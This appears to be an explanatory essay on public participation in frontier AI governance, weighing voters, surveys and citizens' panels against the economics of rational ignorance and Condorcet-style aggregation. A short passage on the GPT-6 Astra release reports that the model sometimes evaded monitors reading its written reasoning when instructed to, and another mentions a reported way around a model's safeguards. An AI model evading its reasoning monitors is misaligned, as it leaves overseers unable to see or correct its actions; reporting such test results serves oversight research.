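# Public participation in frontier AI decisions and the problem of rational ignorance

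## Frontier AI decisions and the ways the public can take part

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Public participation in frontier AI means involving ordinary citizens in decisions about how those models should behave, when a company may release them, what laws their makers must obey, and where to build the data centres that run them. Citizens can take part by voting, answering a survey, or spending several weekends on a panel chosen by lot. A long-standing concern about all of these methods is that most people have little reason to study a public question, because learning about it takes time and one person's opinion will almost never settle it. Economists call this rational ignorance.

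The political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026), describes "a handful of frontier AI companies and a couple of governments" deciding for everyone else. Her description is fair for decisions about model behaviour and release, but less accurate for those about state laws and data centres.

### Who decides what

Developers write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI does this in a public document called the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it combines a small set of hard rules, which users cannot override, with a larger set of defaults, which they can. A hard rule bars help with making a bomb. No hard rule bars writing a business plan for a tobacco company, and in the Model Spec's worked example, the model should write the plan without first demanding an ethical justification.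 Many people would disagree with that choice. Any OpenAI employee may propose a change, and a group of staff from across the company approves the final text. Outsiders have no vote, but they can comment, and OpenAI credits public feedback with many past changes. Anthropic's counterpart for its Claude models is a "constitution". According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote the January 2026 version with input from the model itself and a few outside experts.

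Release decisions follow a different route inside the same companies. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a stated goal. After this finding and a separate security incident, the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. A limited set of organisations got it first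 and paying ChatGPT customers were to follow within days, while the strongest cyber functions stayed with a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

OpenAI took each of those steps on its own authority. Under its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders on whether a model is safe enough to deploy. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. The board and the trust must explicitly approve the decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks.

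The US government takes part in frontier AI decisions mostly when companies invite it. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review in which companies may let officials examine their strongest models for up to 30 days before release, a shorter window than some in the industry had expected, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement, as quoted in the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Three months later, the White House had still not published the testing framework it had completed in August, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported, so citizens who wanted to comment on the framework could not read it. The government can also compel companies to act, as it did in June when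 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic had to take both offline for more than two weeks, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026).

Legislatures set the legal duties of AI developers. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. OpenAI (2026) responded with a Frontier Governance Framework that matches its practices to the California act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. New York has also legislated. The law firm Pillsbury noted in June 2026 that a bipartisan federal draft would temporarily override some state AI laws, so the states' power to legislate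 is in dispute.

The most local of these decisions concern data centres. In the United States, city councils and county boards usually control land use, while utilities and state regulators decide the power supply. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing land for Project Blue, a large data-centre complex, after crowded public meetings. Residents could form a view on water and electricity bills without understanding how a language model works.

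### How citizens can take part

The methods differ in whom they reach, in how much the participants learn before they answer, and in what happens to the answer.

| Form | Who takes part | How much they learn | What power they have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections and ballot measures | Eligible citizens who choose to vote | As much as each voter cares to | Binding: voters choose lawmakers, or pass or reject a measure |
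| Opinion polls | A sample meant to mirror the population, often about a thousand people | Little beyond the wording of the question | None, though politicians and companies may take notice |
| Open comment | Anyone who writes in, which favours organised groups | Whatever they already know or look up | Advisory; US agencies must consider significant comments on a proposed rule, companies need not |
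| Company surveys | People whom the company recruits, or its own users | Usually little; they react to examples | The company picks the questions and decides what to adopt |
| Deliberative polls | A random sample, typically of a few hundred | Balanced briefing, small-group discussion, questions to experts | Advisory; organisers publish opinions from before and after |
| Citizens' assemblies | Often 50 to 150 people, drawn by lot to match the population | Several days or months of evidence and debate | Written recommendations, which the sponsor may promise to answer |

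Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies are both mini-publics, which are groups of citizens, chosen largely by lot, who learn about an issue, discuss it and give a judgement. Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, distinguishes participatory democracy, which aims for breadth, from deliberative democracy, which gives up breadth for depth. No form in the table combines participation by a whole population, long study and binding power.

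Voting gives the public only narrow binding power over frontier AI decisions. A voter who cares about AI must choose between candidates who also differ on taxes, schools and war. A ballot measure covers a single question, but voters can only answer yes or no, and only some states and cities hold such votes. Neither gives anyone a vote on the Model Spec. Most people who use these models also live outside the places whose voters could pass laws on the developers. Landemore reports that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026.

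Open comment often gives the public less influence than it appears to. Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 after hearings, seminars and written submissions, but Ter-Minassian found it unclear whether the public's contributions had changed the bill's provisions.

Company surveys can lead to changes in the rules for model behaviour. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, all able to read English. Each participant ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts chosen by OpenAI and explained the rankings, without reading the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. Researchers and a reasoning model then turned the patterns of disagreement into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside. Changes were less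 likely for rules with higher authority in the Model Spec. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected their views.

Meta has come closer to the deliberative model. In 2022, it worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab to bring together nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries for small online group discussions about harassment in virtual reality. It held two smaller forums on generative AI over the next two years. These discussions took more of the participants' time than a survey does, but Meta still chose the topics and kept the power to decide.

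France's 2019 Citizens' Convention on Climate shows how much further an assembly can go. Its organisers drew 150 people by lot to match the country on six characteristics, including age, education and region, and paid them for their time. The members met for seven sessions over several months, with help from legal and technical experts, and wrote 149 proposals, which the president had promised to pass on "without a filter". Ter-Minassian reports that the government later diluted several of the main ones. Not every event called an assembly has these features. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports on a one-day "stakeholder assembly" on AI and data that produced, among other things, a call for a citizens' assembly.

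AI-run interviews are a newer method that does not fit the table well. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week. Landemore wants AI companies to start with a similar global consultation, followed by online discussion among citizens and then citizens' assemblies. Each slower stage could overrule the faster one before it. AI interviews are attractive because they are fast, but Landemore concedes that chatbot users are not a fair sample of humanity and that a model summarising their views may understate the differences between them.

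### What counts as a better decision

Whether public input improves a decision depends on what "improves" means. It could mean that decision-makers are right about the facts more often, such as whether a safeguard will work. It could mean that the decision better fits people's considered values, the ones they hold after hearing the arguments and facing the trade-offs. Or it could mean that the public, including people who would have chosen differently, accepts the decision as more legitimate.

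A rule can match people's preferences without being an effective safeguard or persuading people that they were properly consulted. In OpenAI's survey, participants agreed about 80% of the time with an AI model that ranked the same responses by the Model Spec. This suggests that the Model Spec fits people's preferences, but it doesn't show whether any safeguard works. The evidence is weak even on values, because participants judged each response in isolation. In OpenAI's own example, they could approve of erotica without having to consider children's safety. OpenAI also worried that a process with so many automated parts might not earn enough legitimacy, since people find such parts hard to interpret.

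Acceptance is the easiest of the three to fake, because a company that consults widely and changes nothing may still gain unearned trust. A rise in trust therefore means little unless one knows what the company did with the public's answers.

Supporters of participation sometimes treat different standards as one. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on those principles. In some areas its outputs were less biased than those of a model trained on Anthropic's own principles. Landemore takes this as proof that public input can make a model better as well as more legitimate. That may be true, but "less biased" combines a measurement, which can be right or wrong, with a judgement about which differences in treatment are unfair.

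### Facts and values in one release decision

The release of GPT-6 Astra raised both kinds of question. Whether the model can break into well-defended systems without help, and whether its safeguards will withstand people who try to get round them, are factual questions that tests can help answer. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was much harder to manipulate than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. In the same tests, however, Astra sometimes managed to evade the monitors that read its written reasoning when researchers instructed it to. A citizen with no training in computer security has little to add on these questions.

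Tests cannot show whether a model's remaining risk is worth taking. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with dangerous capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, but how much is sufficient depends on what one stands to lose. A security team that wants to find software flaws before attackers do may welcome the model, while a hospital with old software and no security team may want OpenAI to wait longer. Both could accept all of OpenAI's test results and still disagree about when to release the model. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic presents evidence about capabilities and safeguards, then states separately whether the benefits justify the risks.

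In practice, technical questions and value judgements overlap. OpenAI tightened its controls in August, before it had shown that Astra had reached the Critical level, because it could not rule that out. Acting on suspicion means accepting some needless delay in exchange for fewer disasters, so what looks like a technical finding includes a value judgement. Value judgements also depend on facts, since hardly anyone can say how much risk is acceptable without some idea of how large the risk is. The distinction still matters for deciding who should take part. OpenAI itself argues that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in a field like mathematics but cannot determine which trade-offs to make in ethics. This limit applies to human experts as well.

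### The central dispute

Public choice theorists study politics with the tools of economics and assume that voters, officials and lobbies all respond to incentives. They doubt that wider input helps, because if citizens gain almost nothing by studying AI policy, asking more of them only collects more guesses, perhaps all biased in the same direction, and organised interests will exploit the confusion. Defenders of expert-led governance add that votes do not establish scientific truth and that AI moves faster than public debate. Ter-Minassian sets out both of these arguments but favours a mixture of expert and public judgement. Deliberative democrats such as Landemore reply that the setting produces much of the ignorance, and that the same people, if randomly selected and given time, pay, good evidence and a chance to talk with one another, will reason well enough to be worth hearing. The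 two camps therefore disagree about whether a change of setting can improve what people know and how they judge, and about whether a few hundred informed citizens can affect a decision that a company or a legislature still controls. Public choice also gives reason to doubt the present decision-makers, since an executive deciding whether to release a profitable model responds to incentives too.

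## Why a voter has little reason to study AI policy, and a panel member has more

Whether a change of setting can improve what people know depends on why they know so little. The standard account of rational ignorance comes from *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), by the American economist Anthony Downs. A citizen who wants to choose well between two candidates has to find out what each proposes, work out what the proposals would do, and judge which result would be better. Downs weighed the effort this takes against the benefit of a better-informed vote.

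### The voter's calculation

Downs's argument reduces to one inequality. Study pays only if

g × p × B > C

Here g is how much study raises the voter's chance of picking the better option, p is the pivotal probability (the chance that this one vote decides the outcome), B is the benefit if the better option wins, and C is what the voter gives up to study. The terms on the left are multiplied because study is worth nothing unless it improves the vote, the vote decides the election, and the better option makes a difference.

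The chance that one vote will decide a large election is tiny. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) estimated this chance a week before the 2008 US presidential election, using forecasts based on the latest polls. For each state, the estimate multiplied the chance that the winner would need the state by the chance that the state's vote would be tied if it was needed. The average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. The chance was highest in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, at about 1 in 10 million. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, a prominent defender of Downs's argument, relies on the average figure.

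Suppose the better president is worth $1,000 to a self-interested voter, and study raises the voter's chance of picking the better candidate from 50% to 55%. If the chance of casting the deciding vote is 1 in 60 million, the expected return on studying is 0.05 × 1/60,000,000 × $1,000, or less than one ten-thousandth of a cent. For a voter who values time at $20 an hour, an hour of study pays only if the better president is worth at least $24 billion to that voter personally.

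Downs knew that some people follow politics because they enjoy it or think it a duty, and for them C is low or even negative. But the philosopher Gibbons points out in *Political Ignorance is Both Rational and Radical* that enjoyment does not lead people to everything they need to know. Someone may read about every new AI model for fun and never look at the liability clause in an AI bill.

Voters can also save effort by using shortcuts, such as following a party or a trusted commentator, or voting against whoever is in office when things go badly. In *Deliberative Democracy and Political Ignorance*, Somin (2010) replies that shortcuts work only for people who already know a good deal, including which officials control which policies. This makes shortcuts hard to use for frontier AI. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on its own authority, so a voter who blamed the president for the release would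 have been punishing the wrong person. Voting on results also works badly for a catastrophe, because voters can respond only after it has happened.

### Whether altruism changes the answer

Many people vote for the good of others rather than themselves, and deliberative democrats hope that taking part in politics will make citizens even more public-spirited. Somin argues that more public spirit would not solve rational ignorance, because even a perfect altruist would see that studying to cast one better-informed vote has almost no chance of benefiting anybody, and would give time or money to a charity instead.

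Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan had already answered this argument in *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007). An altruist counts the benefit to everyone, so B grows with the population. The chance that one vote decides the election shrinks as the electorate grows, but only in proportion. If forecasters expect a close race among 100 million voters and think the winning margin could fall anywhere within a range of ten percentage points, that range holds about 10 million possible margins, one of which is a tie. With 200 million voters it holds 20 million, so the chance of a tie halves, but twice as many people benefit from a better result. An altruist's vote is therefore worth about as much in a large country as in a small one.

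If the election's outcome makes a difference of $1,000 to each of 340 million Americans, the expected social benefit of study is about $283, assuming the same five-point gain in accuracy and the same 1 in 60 million chance of casting the deciding vote. The benefit would have been $1,700 in the four states where a vote counted most in 2008, and $17 in a state so safe that the chance was 1 in a billion.

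Somin's claim is therefore too strong, because it is based on the small chance that a vote matters and leaves out how many people the vote would affect if it did. The comparison with charity still has some force. If the five-point gain takes five hours of reading, the altruist produces about $57 of benefit an hour, which is more than many people could earn and donate. If it takes forty hours, the benefit falls to about $7 an hour, and most people would do more good by working overtime and donating the wages.

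The five-point gain is also an assumption. The philosophers Jason Brennan and Christopher Freiman, whose argument Gibbons finds persuasive, hold that the altruistic case for voting applies only to a small group of people who are unusually well placed to judge. For everyone else, the reading needed to join that group may not be worth the effort. A voter who reads only what supports their existing opinion may become no more accurate, or even less so.

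Large stakes make the altruist's case look stronger. Suppose the better president would lower the chance of an AI disaster that kills everyone by one in a thousand. That is 340,000 expected deaths avoided among Americans. Multiplying by the five-point gain and the 1-in-60-million chance gives about 0.0003 of a life. At $10 million a life, somewhat less than US agencies use when they weigh safety rules, an altruist's study would be worth about $2,800, and counting the rest of the world would multiply that by 24. For a self-interested voter who values their own life at the same $10 million, it would still be worth less than a thousandth of a cent.

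Nearly all of the altruist's $2,800 comes from assuming that the better president would lower the risk by one in a thousand. If the reduction were one in a million, the figure would be $2.80. The larger reduction requires candidates who differ sharply on AI and a winner who can control what companies do, perhaps including companies abroad. The voter must also be able to tell which candidate's policy is safer, and this is the weakest part of the argument. People who have worked on AI risk for years disagree about whether slowing American developers would reduce the danger or hand the lead to less careful rivals. If a few evenings of reading leave a voter no better at answering that question, g is zero and studying has no value, regardless of how bad the disaster would be.

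### AI risk and the rational voter

Some people who worry about AI apply the voter model to beliefs as well as votes. An ordinary person's mistaken belief about AI risk barely changes the risk, so that person loses almost nothing by being wrong. People can then believe whatever suits their politics or makes them look clever and sane. The economist Bryan Caplan uses the term "rational irrationality" for indulging comfortable false beliefs when being wrong does the believer little harm. Even a weak motive can be enough to sway someone. For example, a shareholder in Nvidia or Alphabet has a small financial reason to think the danger is exaggerated, and no comparable personal reason to find out whether it is. A society could drift this way into a disaster that almost all its members would have made sacrifices to avoid.

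Rational ignorance is a good reason to expect opinions about AI risk to be unreliable, but not to expect them to lean in a particular direction. Someone who enjoys gloomy forecasts suffers no more from being wrong than someone who finds them silly.

Rational ignorance also describes the public better than the people who build the models. Suppose one engineer's work at a frontier company raises the chance of human extinction by 0.001%. A self-interested engineer might ignore the personal risk because it is small compared with a salary and a career. Across eight billion people, though, that risk amounts to 80,000 expected deaths, so an engineer who gives strangers even a little weight could not reasonably ignore it. The heads of the companies have far more influence over the outcome and therefore strong reason to study it. If they take too much risk, a likelier explanation than ignorance is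 that they keep much of the gain while everyone else shares the danger.

### What people know about politics and AI

Surveys support Downs's view that most people learn little about politics, though a low score doesn't show why someone hasn't learned more. By Somin's count, respondents to the 2000 National Election Study, a survey of more than 1,800 Americans, answered an average of 14.4 out of 31 basic questions correctly. Many questions offered only two or three answers, so guessing alone would have produced a score of about 8.5. A quarter of respondents did no better than that. When Somin dropped five questions of little political value, such as the candidates' home states, the share who did no better than guessing rose to about a third.

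Voters also know little about specific policies, even prominent ones. In May 2009, while Congress was debating a "cap and trade" system to limit carbon emissions, a poll Somin cites found that only 24% of Americans knew the proposal had to do with the environment. Another 46% thought it would reform health care or regulate Wall Street.

Scores on basic civics are higher. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans’ Knowledge of Civics Increases, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2025) reported that 70% of US adults could name all three branches of government, up from 65% a year earlier. In the center's 2026 survey, two-thirds could. Somin cites a 2006 poll in which only 42% could, so either Americans' knowledge has improved since then or the pollsters asked the question differently.

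Americans' familiarity with AI has grown much faster than their knowledge of it. In February 2026, 48% said they had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked instead how much people felt they knew about AI. In March 2026, 14% said a great deal and 31% a good amount, for a total of 45%, slightly lower than the 47% in April 2025.

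People's ratings of their own AI literacy are a poor guide to what they know. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found that these ratings did not match objective measures. A factual question is more informative. The Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, asked people what a chatbot is doing when it answers them, and published the results in *How do people think AI works?* (2026). Only 28% chose the correct answer, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Another 45% thought that it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% that it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% that a human in the background writes each reply. Regular users did no better, at 27%, so using a chatbot does not seem to teach people how it works.

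Many chatbots now search the web before they reply, so the answer "looking it up" is less wrong than it sounds. A citizen can also have a sensible view on who should pay for the harm a model causes without knowing how it generates text. But someone who thinks the company stored every answer in advance will probably also think it could delete the dangerous ones, and so will underestimate how hard it is to make a model safe.

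The best evidence on how much people study AI comes from their browsing records. *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2025) covers about 2.5 million page visits made in March 2025 by 900 US adults who had agreed to share their data. Of these adults, 93% opened at least one page that mentioned AI, usually in passing, but only 8% opened a news article that discussed it in depth. One in ten searched for something related to AI, and the most common searches combined the words "AI" and "ChatGPT", which suggests that many of these people wanted to use the tool rather than read about it. Pages that focused on AI, including the chatbots' own sites, made up less than 0.05% of all visits.

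The records suggest that in an ordinary month very few Americans used a browser to read about AI at any length, as Downs's inequality predicts. People may still have learned about AI from apps, television, conversation or pages behind a login, which the records leave out. Interest in AI has also grown since the records were collected.

### People who do not know what they are missing

The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman accepted Downs's facts but thought his explanation was wrong. In Downs's account, voters don't study because they have at least a rough sense that their votes will not matter. As Gibbons recounts, Friedman pointed out that most people who do not register to vote give other reasons. People who have never thought about the odds of deciding an election cannot have stayed ignorant because the odds were low. On this view their ignorance is "radical", meaning that they do not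 know what they do not know. Work and family take up their attention, and it never occurs to them to study a policy.

If Friedman is right, stronger incentives could fail to make people better informed. A larger stake in a decision gives people a reason to look for information, but they can only look for things they suspect exist. A person who has never heard of OpenAI's Model Spec cannot judge whether reading it is worth the time. Giving that person much more influence would not change this unless somebody also mentioned the document.

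Gibbons replies that the two explanations are compatible because people can respond to incentives without calculating anything. They may prefer to do something else, or avoid politics because they find it stressful, without noticing that they have made a choice. Gibbons conjectures that rational ignorance explains more of what people don't know about basic facts and topics they hear discussed, and that radical ignorance explains more of what they don't know about obscure ones.

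The AI surveys show signs of both kinds of ignorance. About half of Americans have heard a lot about AI, but few seem to read about it at length, and many of them presumably know there is more to learn and would rather not. The people who think a chatbot looks up answers in a database have no reason to look for another explanation, because they think they already have one.

Gibbons argues that incentives can also overcome radical ignorance if they show people what to learn. Paying people to pass a civics test does this, because the test sets out what they need to know. Friedman and a co-author, Anthony Evans, concede this case but regard it as rare. Somin's favoured remedy is "foot voting", which means letting people choose which state or city to live under by moving there. A family about to move has a strong reason to compare places, because its choice decides where it will live, but nothing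 shows it which laws it has failed to ask about.

Gibbons thinks the difficulty of the subject matters more than which kind of ignorance people have. Most people would memorise the branches of government if they were paid enough, but no amount of money would turn most people into first-rate drummers. Predicting what a new law will do to a complicated society may be even harder than learning to drum that well.

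### The panel member's calculation

Both sides of Downs's inequality change for citizens who join a panel. On a panel of 201 people who decide by majority vote, one member's vote is pivotal if the other 200 split 100 to 100. If each of them is equally likely to vote either way, the chance of an even split is the number of ways to pick 100 people out of 200, divided by 2 to the power of 200. This is about 5.6%, more than three million times the average voter's chance of casting a pivotal vote in 2008.

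A panel usually only advises its sponsor, so this figure must be multiplied by the chance that the panel's verdict leads the sponsor to do something it would not otherwise have done. The French government weakened several of its climate assembly's main proposals, and Meta kept the final say over everything its forums discussed, so one tenth may be a generous estimate of that chance. The table keeps the earlier assumptions of a five-point gain in accuracy and a question worth $1,000 to each of 340 million people.

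| Who studies | Chance of changing the outcome | Value of study to a self-interested person | Value of study to a full altruist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average US voter, 2008 | 1 in 60 million | Under 0.0001 cents | $283 |
| Voter in the four states where a vote mattered most | 1 in 10 million | 0.0005 cents | $1,700 |
| Panel member, if the sponsor always follows the panel | 5.6% | $2.82 | $958 million |
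| Panel member, if the panel changes the decision one time in ten | 0.56% | 28 cents | $96 million |

An altruist has far more reason to study the issue as a panel member than as a voter, even on a much smaller question. If the decision is worth only $1 to each person and the panel changes the outcome one time in ten, one member's studying still has an expected social benefit of about $96,000.

The coin-flip assumption, however, overstates a panel member's chance of casting the deciding vote. If each of the other members has a 60% chance of favouring the same side, the chance of an exact tie falls from 5.6% to about 0.1%. If every possible split is equally likely, it is 1 in 201, or 0.5%. Both are still at least tens of thousands of times the voter's chance. The formula also leaves out persuasion, and so understates a member's influence, since a member who has done the reading may change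 several votes besides their own.

Influence alone gives a self-interested panel member little reason to study. At $20 an hour, $2.82 pays for about eight minutes of study, and 28 cents pays for less than one. If panels get ordinary people to learn, it must be mostly because they lower the cost of learning or because members have motives other than money.

Pay compensates panel members for their time. A member who receives $200 for ten hours and values the time at $200 loses nothing by attending, and then even 28 cents is a reason to listen. But organisers normally pay for attendance, not learning, so a member who daydreams through every session collects the same fee. The fixed timetable helps, because people who are already in the room have little else to do, and listening takes only effort. A member can still rely on the others to do the reading, though in a small group someone may ask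 what they think.

Briefings reduce the work of finding information. The organisers collect and sort the material, and experts answer questions on the spot, so members can spend their time weighing evidence. Downs also counted analysing and evaluating information as part of its cost, and members must still do most of that work themselves.

A briefing also reduces radical ignorance, which a larger stake alone could not do, because it tells people what there is to know. A member who has never heard of the Model Spec can find it in the pack, along with the objections to it. The briefing helps only with what the organisers include, though, and members are unlikely to ask about a risk or a policy that nobody has mentioned to them. Members can learn in a few hours what OpenAI's safeguards are meant to do and which groups would be harmed if those safeguards failed. But even with a good pack and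 a paid weekend, they will still depend on specialists to tell them how likely a failure is.

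## When many poorly informed votes still produce the right answer

Voters who study very little may still choose well as a group. If they err about equally often in both directions, their errors cancel out in the count, and what little they know decides the result. The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet proved a version of this in 1785. His theorem and later ones based on it form the technical core of arguments that democracy tends to reach correct decisions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*.

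### Condorcet's jury theorem

Imagine a referendum on two AI safety bills. Everyone wants fewer accidents, and one of the bills would in fact prevent more of them. Condorcet's theorem assumes that each voter has the same chance p of picking the better bill, that p is above 50%, and that voters err independently, so that one person's mistake does not make another's more likely. With an odd number of voters N, the chance that the majority is right is the sum, over every k from (N + 1)/2 to N, of

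N! / (k! (N − k)!) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k)

This chance rises towards 100% as N grows. If each voter is right 51% of the time, a majority of 1,001 voters is right about 74% of the time. A million such voters are almost always right, because the better bill leads by 20,000 votes on average, while luck typically moves the lead by only about 1,000. If each voter is right 49% of the time, a majority of 1,001 voters is right only 26% of the time, and a million voters almost always choose the worse bill.

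Voters need not all be equally good judges. *When is Condorcet's Jury Theorem valid?* (Berend and Paroush, 1998) gives the exact conditions under which the theorem holds for voters who differ in competence but vote independently. Independence is harder to do without. If all 1,001 voters copy one commentator who is right 51% of the time, the majority is also right 51% of the time, however many people vote. Real voters fall somewhere between independence and copying, since they share parties, newspapers and, increasingly, AI assistants.

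The theorem also requires a question with a right answer that everyone would want if they knew it, such as which bill would prevent more accidents. It doesn't apply to the question of how many accidents are worth tolerating for the sake of a useful model. Counting more votes on that question measures what people want but doesn't make their answer more accurate.

### The miracle of aggregation

The better of two bills can win even if most voters know nothing about either. Suppose 2% of voters know which bill is better and the other 98% guess at random. Half of the guessers pick the better bill, which adds 49 percentage points to the 2 from the informed voters, so it wins with 51%. Political scientists call this the "miracle of aggregation".

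The miracle depends on the guesses being evenly split. If 2% of voters are informed and the rest pick the better bill only 48% of the time, the guessers contribute 47.04 percentage points instead of 49, and the bill loses with 49.04% of the vote. The guessers can lean the wrong way by only about one point before the better bill loses. A larger informed group can outvote a larger lean. When 10% of voters know the answer, the better bill wins if more than 44.4% of the rest choose it, and when 20% know, it needs more than 37.5%. The argument therefore depends on how many people are informed and whether the others lean one way, which only evidence about actual opinions can settle.

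### When voters choose how much to learn

Condorcet treated p, the probability that a voter is right, as fixed, but Downs's argument implies that it falls as the electorate grows, because each voter then has less reason to study the issue. A larger electorate therefore averages out more individual errors, but each voter is also more likely to make one. *Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?* (Martinelli 2003) works out which effect is larger.

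In Martinelli's model, voters choose between two options without knowing which is better for them. Each voter chooses an amount of study x and is then right with probability 1/2 + x. Study costs C(x), and every extra bit of accuracy costs more than the last. The right result is worth r to each voter. A self-interested voter keeps studying until the next bit of accuracy costs as much as it is expected to return:

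C′(x) = (pivotal probability) × r

Here C′ is the marginal cost of accuracy, and C″ is the rate at which that marginal cost rises. When voters know little, the pivotal probability in this model is about 0.8 divided by the square root of N, so it shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows but never reaches it. Voters therefore study less and less, as Downs expected. Whether the electorate still chooses well depends on the cost of study at the start, when x is zero.

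| At zero study | What this means | Chance that a very large electorate is right |
|---|---|---|
| C′(0) > 0 | Even the first scrap of knowledge has a price | 50% |
| C′(0) = 0, C″(0) infinite | The first scrap is free, but the price of more shoots up at once | 50% |
| C′(0) = 0, C″(0) positive and finite | The first scrap is free and the price climbs steadily | Between 50% and 100% |
| C′(0) = 0, C″(0) = 0 | The first scrap is free and the price stays close to zero for a while | Approaches 100% |

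If learning even a little takes effort, nobody in a large enough electorate will make that effort, and the election becomes a coin toss. If the first bit of learning takes no effort, everyone learns something, and the result depends on how fast each voter's advantage over guessing shrinks as the electorate grows. The random part of the vote share shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of voters. If the effort needed for each further gain in accuracy rises steadily from zero, voters' advantage shrinks at the same rate, so a larger electorate chooses neither better nor worse. If that effort stays near zero for the first few gains, the advantage shrinks more slowly than the random part, and a large electorate almost always chooses the better option.

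Martinelli worked through two examples, with costs of x² and x³, in which a right decision is worth 1 to each voter. The last row applies the same formulas to a million voters.

| Voters | Cost x²: each voter right | Cost x²: majority right | Cost x³: each voter right | Cost x³: majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 53.2% | 74% | 58.2% | 95% |
| 1,001 | 51.0% | 74% | 53.2% | 98% |
| 1 million | 50.03% | 74% | 50.15% | 99.9% |

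Under the x³ cost, a million voters who are each barely more accurate than a coin flip almost always reach the right answer, but extra voters don't make the group more accurate under the x² cost. A person deciding alone would do better than any of these groups, because in both examples someone whose choice settles the matter would study until certain.

In these examples, though, study is very cheap. If the right decision is worth $1,000 to each voter, a voter with the x² cost can become certain of the answer for $250. If study were a hundred times more expensive, so that certainty cost $25,000, a large electorate would be right only 50.3% of the time. With the same increase in the x³ case, a million voters would still be right about 95% of the time. Committed partisans, who never study, also weaken the result. If they make up half the electorate and split evenly, the 74% in the x² example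 falls to about 65%.

More seriously, the model greatly overstates how often one vote matters. For the roughly 130 million people who voted in the 2008 US presidential election, its formula gives each vote a chance of up to about 1 in 14,000 of deciding the outcome. The estimate based on actual forecasts was 1 in 60 million. The estimates differ because Martinelli's voters err independently and their elections are almost always nearly tied, whereas real electorates swing by several points together, for reasons that may have nothing to do with which option is better. A swing of that size in the wrong direction would outweigh an advantage of 0.15 points, as in the bottom row of the table.

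Altruism helps because an altruist's reason to study does not weaken as the electorate grows. A large electorate of altruists could keep studying even if learning the first small piece of information took modest effort.

### Whether the first scraps of AI knowledge are free

Martinelli thought the favourable conditions were plausible, because people come across political information in everyday life and need to pay only a little attention to learn from it. Downs had conceded that such information is freely available, but doubted that people would bother to take it in.

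People do seem to come across news about AI with almost no effort. In the browsing records from March 2025, 93% of American adults opened at least one page that mentioned AI. But C is the cost of becoming slightly more likely to choose the right policy, and a passing mention may not make a voter any more likely to do so. For example, a bill might require outside tests of whether a model can evade the software that monitors its written reasoning. Before forming a useful view on the bill, a voter has to learn that models write out their reasoning, that companies monitor it, and that the monitoring sometimes fails. If the first hour of reading doesn't improve the voter's chance of choosing correctly and only the second does, a self-interested voter will not start, and the election is a coin toss, as in the top row of the cost table.

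A proposed data centre is an easier case. Residents who see a local headline about water use, or look at their electricity bill, have learned something relevant without trying. Martinelli shows that if everyone receives even a little accurate information without seeking it, each voter's accuracy stays a fixed distance above 50% and Condorcet's conclusion holds in full. But the information has to be accurate. Someone who has picked up the mistaken idea that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database may judge a safety bill less accurately than someone who has never thought about how chatbots work.

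Nobody seems to have measured how much a few minutes of attention improves a voter's judgement of AI policy. The improvement probably varies a great deal between questions, and it seems likely to be smallest for technical ones about frontier models.

### Unequal skill and low expectations

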